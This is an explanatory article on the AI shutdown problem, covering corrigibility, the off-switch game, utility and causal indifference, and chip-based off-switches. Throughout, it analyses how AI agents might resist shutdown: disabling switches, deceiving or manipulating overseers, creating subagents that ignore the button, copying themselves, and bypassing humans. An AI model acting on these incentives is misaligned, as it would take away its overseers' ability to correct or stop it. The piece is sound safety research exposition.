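# Will an AI let itself be switched off? Shutdown theory and off-switches built into AI chips

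## What it means to switch an AI off

On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme broadcast *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing. Near the end, Turing considered machines that might think more intelligently than people do. He said that people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines under control, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments". He made the remark in passing and did not ask whether such a machine would let people turn it off.

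Two groups of researchers have since worked on that question, mostly independently. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have proved results about when an AI agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) would accept, resist or seek its own shutdown. Chip designers have proposed processors that stop working unless an outside party keeps authorising them. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "off", because the parts of an AI system can stop separately.

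### What there is to switch off

Most current AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple computing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the numbers that represent the strength of those connections. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The result is a very large set of numbers stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Some developers publish their weights for download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the file on their own servers.

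A model's weights do nothing while they sit in storage. To run the model, an operator loads them into accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic involved. The most common kind is the GPU, originally designed for computer graphics. Google makes its own kind, the TPU. A data centre holds large numbers of these chips in networked servers.

An instance is one running copy of a model. It has its own task and its own record of what it has done, and a single set of weights can support many instances at once. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in a cluster of instances of a smaller, open-source model. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's.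 By then the small instances no longer exist, but their weights do, and anyone could start the same model again. An instance isn't tied to a particular chip either. Arbel and colleagues point out that even one conversation can jump between many chips in different parts of the world.

Ending an instance stops its current work and discards its running state, along with any record the operator has not saved, but leaves the model intact. Turing gave the underlying reason in his 1951 talk. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it can imitate any rival calculating machine, so a programme is not tied to the machine running it.

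Philosophers disagree about whether stopping an instance ends anything more than that instance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a view in which character resides in the model, so a single "helpful assistant" mind can be present in all the servers running it. The main objection is that separate instances have no psychological connections to one another. The dispute changes little for the person switching the AI off, because on either view stopping one instance leaves the others running.

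There are four ways to stop a running AI:

- People can ask the agent to stop, and rely on it to do so.
- An operator can end the agent's job in software, by telling the computers to stop running it.
- Whoever holds the signing keys can let a chip's operating licence lapse, a licence being a signed, expiring authorisation without which the chip does no useful work.
- Somebody can cut the electricity, though backup power may keep the machines going for a time.

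Stopping jobs in software is already routine. OpenAI's *Control Room* tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself goes down. This makes it a dead man's switch, a mechanism that stops a machine unless the machine keeps receiving permission to run. Operating licences would build the same principle into the chip.

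None of the four methods deletes the weights, and deletion is hard to complete once copies have spread. A request to stop works only if the agent complies. The other three methods act on the software, the chip or the power supply around the agent, though an agent that can reach those may have some influence over them too.

### Shutdownable and corrigible

"Shutdownable" is the narrower of the two terms that theorists use. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) calls an agent shutdownable if and only if it shuts down when people want it to. The definition applies whether the agent stops willingly or because it has no choice.

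"Corrigible" is broader. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply it to an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives that rational agents have by default to resist. They list four requirements as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
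2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The last requirement is that a corrigible agent may create subagents, which are other AI systems or copies of itself, only if they are also corrigible. Together, the requirements are appealing because nobody has to get the agent's goals right the first time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls corrigibility an "amoral" target because designers need not write down all of human morality as long as the system stays open to correction when it goes wrong.

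Thornley's shutdown problem takes one part of this and adds a demand for usefulness. The task is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

Soares and colleagues posed the problem, using the button as a small model of corrigibility. They set five conditions for the agent's utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. The function must reward shutdown when someone presses the button, give no incentive to prevent the press, give no incentive to cause it, favour building subagents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands, and otherwise leave the agent maximising its ordinary goal. The three lists share some conditions but are not the same.

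| Requirement | Corrigibility (Soares and colleagues) | Button model (Soares and colleagues) | Shutdown problem (Thornley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down on command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not prevent the command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not cause the command | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts changes to itself | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Does not deceive its programmers | Yes | Only about the button | Only about the button |
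| Repairs broken safety measures | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Creates only subagents that obey shutdown | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Otherwise does its job well | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

An agent could therefore meet Thornley's three conditions and still lie about its work or fail to report a broken shutdown button. It could also start subagents that no button can shut down, which matters a good deal for software that runs in many copies. The competence requirement rules out the trivial solution of a machine that is easy to stop because it does nothing. Thornley also gives a commercial reason for this requirement. If the only shutdownable agents available are useless, developers may build useful ones that are not shutdownable.

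Soares and colleagues included a ban on causing shutdown because an agent with a strong enough incentive to be off, and no way of pressing the button itself, might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. Both points seem right, and they conflict only if a design cannot distinguish an agent that reports its own fault from one that misbehaves to get attention.

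According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023 that an agent should also keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial, and should make sure that shutting down does no harm. Shutting down can be dangerous, as when a self-driving car obeys the command by stopping dead on a motorway.

### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

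Soares and colleagues grant that it is straightforward to make a less powerful agent stop at the press of a button. Problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider alternatives to stopping, such as disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building a new agent that has no button.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the basic reason to expect that it might take one of those options, in a line Thornley quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0. It is sure to succeed if left running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone therefore has an expected score of 0.9. Disabling the switch removes that risk but takes a little time, which lowers the chance of success from 100 to 98 per cent, so its expected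 score is 0.98. A robot that picks the action with the higher expected score disables the switch.

Nothing in the sum refers to survival. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and a colleague (2016), states that the incentive for self-preservation "is not caused by a built-in instinct". The paper was answering critics who saw no reason for an AI to resist shutdown unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. It replies that a robot could be wholly indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, and would still avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its objective. The argument gives the robot no reason to stay on once the coffee is on the table.

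The same reasoning applies to corrections that don't involve shutdown. An agent that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to pursue it, so the agent has an incentive to stop its programmers from giving it a different one. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even when the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

The argument shows that staying on helps an agent achieve a given goal. Thorstad objects that this doesn't show what an agent with many goals will do, since some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. In the coffee example, a robot would leave its switch alone if it also valued doing so at more than 0.08. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts resistance must explain what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them. They need a stronger explanation for cases where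 carrying on would mean catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also wreck many goals. The objection is sound, and it means that predictions of resistance have to be justified for particular agents. An agent's uncertainty about its goal can also affect whether it resists. This is the idea behind the off-switch game, a two-player model in which a robot may wait for a human who can switch it off.

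### MuZero and Robot

Thornley contrasts two agents. MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, does not know that people could shut it down and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The other agent, Robot, is imaginary. It knows that people could shut it down, has a goal to achieve, and can interfere, perhaps by disabling its off-switch, so whether it shuts down depends partly on what it wants. Thornley adds that readers who object to "knows" and "wants" can take them as shorthand for acting as if the agent knew and wanted, much as MuZero acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent.

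MuZero and Robot might both be shutdownable, but the evidence needed to show it is different. An engineer can check what MuZero is able to affect, but for Robot someone has to establish what its goals are. Thornley notes that even the engineers who oversee the training of today's most capable systems have little idea what goes on inside them.

Proposals for switching AI off divide along this line. An off-switch inside a chip is meant to provide the assurance we have with MuZero, that the machine stops whatever the agent would prefer. Corrigibility is meant to provide an assurance that suits Robot, that the agent could interfere but has no inclination to. MuZero lacks both the knowledge and the means to resist. Thornley observes that large language models, by contrast, sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown and reason that it would keep them from achieving their goals. A lock on a chip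 can take away their means to resist, but not this knowledge.

Soares and colleagues distrust this approach when it is used alone. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent smarter than its designers may find a way around limits they thought were solid. They say a designer whose toaster burns the bread shouldn't fix it by adding a cooling unit to counteract the heating coil. This is a strong argument against building an agent one expects to resist and then relying on limits to stop it. The argument is weaker when nobody can tell what the agent's motives are, because the limits then protect against training that went wrong unnoticed.

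How much a chip lock limits an agent also depends on what else the agent can reach. Thornley lists ways an agent might interfere with shutdown: blocking, deceiving, promising, threatening, copying, distracting, hiding and negotiating. If a chip stops without a fresh licence, the agent has little to block. But promises and threats would still work on the people who issue the licences, and copying would work wherever there is a chip that can run the weights without a licence.

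## An agent unsure of its goal has a reason to accept the off-switch

Russell's coffee robot knew exactly what a delivered coffee was worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to see what changes when a robot works for a person and is unsure what that person wants. They proved that, under the conditions they set, such a robot never does better by bypassing its off-switch, and does worse whenever it has any real doubt about its plan. Any objection to this result therefore has to be about the conditions, most of which later researchers have examined.

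### Three moves and one number

In the game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U but cannot write down her preferences for the robot in advance. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its goal is to get as much value for the human as it can. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off-switch is one way to do this.
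- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the top row. Write π(U) for the probability that she lets through an action of value U. The deference incentive is then

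Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the robot's best alternative, which is to act at once if it expects the action to do good on balance and to switch itself off if it doesn't. A robot with a positive Δ waits.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference is Δ = 8 − 4 = 4, the expected loss that the human prevents.

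Theorem 1 generalises this. A human is rational here if she lets the action through whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. With a rational human, Δ is never negative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is positive and waiting is better than any other move.

If the human is rational, a robot that waits gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting therefore avoids every loss the robot would risk by acting at once and keeps every gain it would give up by switching itself off. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages, which are 4 and 8 in the example. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

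A robot with any doubt about its goal has an incentive to defer to a rational human, but the incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the bad version had a probability of 0.01, Δ would be only 0.2. A robot that is certain of its goal accepts its off-switch only if the human makes no mistakes. If it is certain that U is 10 and the human is rational, it neither gains nor loses by waiting, so Δ = 0. If the human lets the action through only 90 per cent of the time, Δ = −10 × 0.1 = −1, and the robot acts without waiting for her approval.

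### A decision and a lightning strike

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize that a human who switches the robot off has a reason, and they contrast this with a random failure such as lightning.

In the +10/−20 example, the rational human stops the robot 20 per cent of the time. Suppose that, instead, lightning strikes a waiting robot 20 per cent of the time. Lightning hits good and bad plans alike, so waiting is now worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Acting at once is still worth 4, which makes Δ = −0.8. The robot that waits faces the same risk of being off in both cases, but it should wait for the human and act at once when the risk is lightning, because only the human's decision carries information about whether the action is good.

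The same thing happens with any fixed chance of shutdown. The value of waiting becomes a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of being off, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. At best the robot is indifferent, as it is under utility indifference. An operating licence that lapses on a timetable, whatever the robot is doing, would be more like a lightning strike than a decision to switch the robot off.

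### People make mistakes

Nobody is rational in the sense of Theorem 1, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs, mostly when little is at stake. Her chance of letting the action through is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices approach a coin toss. Applied to the +10/−20 example, the formula gives:

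| β | Lets the good version through | Lets the bad version through | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 | −0.1 |

The robot puts up with a good many mistakes before it stops waiting. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 splits the incentive into two parts:

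Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with the action's value, U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if her overruling were unrelated to U. The other term, which is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how closely her choices follow U, offsets that loss. If the robot is very sure of itself, or if her choices have little to do with U, the loss can be larger than the offset, and the robot then has no reason to accept the off-switch.

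"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the paper argues that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. The example also shows that a robot has an incentive to defer only to people whose judgement it rates highly enough, and the robot makes that rating itself.

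The normal distribution and the smooth error curve are assumed for convenience, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) do without them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They treat a human who makes a mistake as a rational human with the opposite preferences, which lets them handle any belief and any pattern of error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that a person who minimises her own utility is a strange model of irrationality. This does not affect the arithmetic, because with two options the mistaken choice is always the one that minimises utility. Their better objection is that the robot in the 2017 version never learns anything about the human's preferences.

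Five numbers turn out to settle the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting at once when

P(bad) × P(human stops it) × average loss > P(good) × P(human blocks it) × average gain.

In the +10/−20 example, a human who is equally reliable in both cases has to be right more than two thirds of the time for waiting to be better than acting. But if she never blocks a good action, the right-hand side is zero and waiting is at least as good as acting, even if she misses most of the bad ones. So a robot that expects its plan to do good on balance has a reason to bypass an overseer who presses the button too often, but not one who presses it too rarely.

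Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer could usefully strengthen this incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In their test, the designer builds a robot for customers whose tastes vary. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

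A robot can also be too sure of its goal to defer to a person. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, and fairly crude approximations of the distribution led to much the same decisions as the best approximation. The result for the single-estimate robot follows from the corollary about agents that are certain of their goal, so the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it. But it does show that engineers can make a robot certain without meaning to, through the ordinary shortcut of keeping only the best estimate.

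### Repeated rounds, costly questions and other sources

The original game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both conditions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a robot learns a human's goals by watching and interacting with her.) In a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, the robot proposes one action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which the other action might be good. Its best move is to disobey the order by doing nothing this round and proposing the other action in the next.

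Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", meaning that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose. The fix depends on her choosing correctly between "wait" and shutdown, and Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as the plans they are judging get longer.

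Breaking plans into small steps would make them easier to judge, but the robot would have to ask constantly. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. In the +10/−20 example, the robot should stop asking once a question reduces the payoff by more than 4. It is less clear whether acting without asking counts as resisting shutdown, since this robot would still stop if told to. The original game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates them, with distinct moves for blocking a shutdown and for causing one.

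Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the human in their game is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly treats deference as "hostage to the information architecture". In the example, a robot that could reliably test whether its plan was the +10 kind or the −20 kind would get the full 8 without a human, compared with 6.8 for waiting for a human who is right 90 per cent of the time.

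So the robot has an incentive to accept the off-switch only while the human knows something it can't find out more reliably elsewhere. A robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off-switch, but its certainty doesn't show that it has learned correctly, because a robot that learned the wrong thing would be just as certain.

### When the robot knows things the human does not

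In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information but keeps the other favourable conditions: shared payoffs, a rational human, no penalty for asking the human, and a single round.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, stopping the AI pays 0, and running the code pays:

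| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a person on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and stops it, while a person on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and lets it run. The overall average payoff is 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The payoffs in the four cells are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, and their average of 7/4 is higher than that of any other pair of strategies.

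Here an AI bypasses a perfectly rational person whose interests it fully shares, because it knows that legacy code can do little harm and she can't tell which code it holds. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without making the outcome worse. More generally, it can always defer to a human who knows everything relevant that it knows, a case that includes Theorem 1. It never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing relevant that it doesn't.

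Between those extremes, informing the human better can make the AI defer less. In another version of the example there are three equally likely operating systems and two kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the best strategy is for the AI to wait every time, for an average payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the AI to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, for an average payoff of 4/3. Because the AI asks only about code B, she knows the code is B whenever it asks, and she can stop it if she has version 1.0, the only combination with a payoff of −5.

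A narrow channel for messages can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. These examples disprove the general claim that more information or communication makes an AI more deferential, but the authors leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They argue that the loss of deference matters even though the AI's choice gives the human the best payoff, because the payoffs may leave out part of what she cares about. An AI that maximises them by avoiding shutdown may then not be serving her.

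Adding a second robot can also produce unexpected results. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), two robots each choose between acting and asking for supervision, unsure whether their interests conflict. A robot with certain beliefs becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

### Whether the robot wants an answer, and whether it obeys

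Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved a version of that result in 1967, showing that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses, provided it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions.

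An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Agents that work with ranges of probability can also turn down free information. An agent that sees any chance of its own updating going wrong will do best to refuse in some situation. Neth thinks realistic agents will see such a chance, since exact updating is computationally intractable. The guarantee therefore fails for these agents, though the argument doesn't establish how often they would avoid asking.

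In the other argument, Neth grants all of Good's conditions. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving Rob or herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

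Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found that an error-prone human can make Δ negative. Neth shows that even a small error rate can do this when the robot is confident. The 1.2 per cent figure assumes that Alice is as likely to err about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. If her errors instead follow the original paper's curve with β = 5, she answers wrongly about 6 per cent of the time, but Rob should still ask, because most of her mistakes are about bookings that hardly matter either way.

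The example also shows that an agent can value a person's information and still have a reason to reject her authority, which an off-switch requires. The original paper does not separate valuing information from accepting authority. At ε = 2 per cent, Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, since it could book the hotel whatever she said. It would lose only if it had to do as she said.

Neth accepts that Rob may be right to overrule an unreliable Alice, as the car is right to overrule the toddler, if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. Neth's most damaging objection is that if deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. In an example Neth borrows from Russell,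 a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough in the plan, it would carry it out without asking. Such failures might be rare, but Neth replies that one irreversible failure could be a catastrophe and that people send misleading signals all the time.

### When the robot's model of human values is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out what can happen when a robot's model is mistaken. A robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. The programmers also have a 10 per cent chance of having made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

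The faulty robot is still uncertain and still treats the human's instructions as evidence. But the risky plan looks better to it than the safe one on either value, so nothing she tells it changes its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the plan loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

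Giving her a shutdown button partway through the risky plan does not help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on and ignores the order. The outcome improves if the programmers hard-code obedience to the button. She can then order the safe plan and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and the loss returns. Utility indifference also fails here if the robot gains even slightly by avoiding the button.

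None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey's 10 per cent is an assumption made for illustration, not an estimate of how common such errors are. The example does show that uncertainty protects the human only if it extends to whatever the designers got wrong. Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about sign errors too would not be enough, because designers would have to do the same for everything that could matter, including the robot's prior and the way it classifies actions, and reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post similarly argued that human mistakes do little harm if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that problems arise when its model of people is false.

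A shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it should not depend on the robot having a correct model of human values. Carey proposes a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. A lock inside a chip might provide the override, but the incentives have to come from the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds them in by ranking deference to humans and access to the switch above the task.

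## Why most goals give an agent a stake in its off-switch

An agent that has the goal of making paperclips and can edit its own code will delete any shutdown routine that would mean fewer paperclips, according to *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment research. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to write a goal that favours shutting down on command, and most of their proofs concern how it fails.

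### Two utility functions and a compensating term

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, a normal utility function scores how well the agent did its task. If somebody presses it, a shutdown utility function applies instead, giving a high score for shutting down and a low score for anything else.

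The trouble is deciding how high the high score should be. Suppose the task is worth 100 and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody presses the button. At a cost of 5 points' worth of work, the agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are then:

| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent the press | Try to cause the press |
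|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 130 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

An agent leaves its shutdown button alone when shutting down scores about as much as carrying on. It will use resources to prevent the button press if shutting down scores too little, or to cause it if shutting down scores too much. But the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. If the agent wins a lottery and its task is suddenly worth 1,000, a shutdown score of 100 is far too low, and the agent has a reason to interfere again.

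Utility indifference, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed, keeps the two sides level by recalculating the score for each action *a* that the agent considers. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a compensating term:

C(a) = E[normal score | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown score | pressed, a]

The first part of C(a) adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, so it loses nothing if somebody presses the button. The second part subtracts the score it expected from shutting down, so it gains nothing from a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not accept even the smallest loss on its task to change the chance of a press. They also prove that it shuts down when the button is pressed, because C(a) is fixed by then and the agent can only raise its score by shutting down well.

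### Nothing in the goal protects the button

The agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so before any press its choices depend only on how well the task will go if nobody presses it. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that has the normal goal and is certain that nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

Soares and colleagues imagine the agent starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the agent loses 1 point of work by making the machinery stop on command, and scores −1,000 on the shutdown function if the machinery keeps going after someone presses the off-switch.

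| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the machinery that does not stop, because the compensating term subtracts the shutdown score and so anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. Arbital's lesson from this is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The same calculation applies when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. The agent won't sabotage the button, but it will make no effort to keep it working. Soares and colleagues think this failure is hard to repair because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique.

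They also found that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Arbital gives a larger example for a related design that treats the probability of a press as fixed. With an asteroid heading for Earth, the agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, then behaves as if this had made the strike less likely.

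After a disappointment, an agent that can't reach its own off-switch might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it, which is what a ban on causing shutdown is meant to prevent. The agent also has a reason to stop good news from leading to shutdown. If the programmers would shut it down on seeing an outcome that its flawed goal rates very highly, it has an incentive to change the programmers so that they wouldn't.

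Even with a perfect way to combine the two functions, an agent would still need a good shutdown function, and Soares and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily write one. Stopping at once can be dangerous, but an agent told to take down a half-finished building before shutting down would have to keep part of itself running for days.

### Causal indifference

The coin example goes wrong because the agent asks what the world is probably like *given that* nobody has pressed the button. It could instead ask what would happen if some outside force kept the button from being pressed, whatever the agent had done. Statisticians write this second question with "do". For example, a barometer reading is evidence about the weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

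Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a design called causal indifference that uses the second question. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[normal score | do(not pressed)] + E[shutdown score | do(pressed)]

The agent plans for both cases and ignores any effect its own actions have on which one occurs. The arm is now useless, because holding the button up leaves the coin at 50 per cent heads. In the construction example, machinery that stops is worth 99 + 0 = 99 and machinery that does not is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent therefore gives up 1 point to build machinery that stops, and for the same reason it avoids creating subagents that ignore the button.

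Carey and Everitt test both designs against their own standard, shutdown instructability. It asks for obedience to every shutdown request, a human "vigilant" enough to make one whenever she should, and a shutdown that does no net harm. They prove that each design meets a version of the standard under certain conditions, provided the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough:

| Condition | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
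|---|---|---|
| An agent with no stake in the request leaves the human vigilant | Required | Required |
| The agent can still obey when the request comes | After any first step it might choose | Under at least one plan |
| Shutting down does no net harm | Under every plan | Under the plan it chooses |
| Every instruction has some chance of being given | Required | Not required |
| What the agent then obeys | Requests that actually arise | Any request, including ones it did not expect |

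The first row is the weak point. In a counterexample that Carey and Everitt construct, the agent earns a small direct reward for manipulating the human, and a manipulated human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she wants it. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her. Her average payoff is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given her 0. The agents manipulate her for the direct reward, not to prevent the request, and their goals don't count the harm to her judgement as a loss. A chatbot trained to keep people talking, which is the paper's running example, might do the same by being engrossing.

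Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, had already described two further faults. To make the agent ignore its influence on the button, the design makes it care only about very unlikely worlds in which a hidden mechanism forces the button down or jams it. In those worlds, a programmer trying to press the button has no effect, so the agent will accept bets that make sense only if people's wish to press the button has no bearing on whether it is pressed.

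The other, more serious fault is that an agent can be indifferent to its button and still resist every other way of stopping it. In some worlds where the button jams, people have tried to stop the agent and failed, and will now try something else, such as bombing it. The agent cares about those worlds and would do better in them if nobody had a second method, so it has a reason to talk people out of having one.

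### Any preference about the button is enough

So far the agents have all maximised expected utility, and a different sort of agent might avoid these problems. Thornley looks at a wider class, defined only by conditions on its preferences. The setting is the shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options:

- **Leave** the button alone, in which case the agent thinks there is a probability *g* that somebody presses it.
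- **Prevent** the press, which lowers the probability to *f*.
- **Cause** the press, which raises the probability to *h*.

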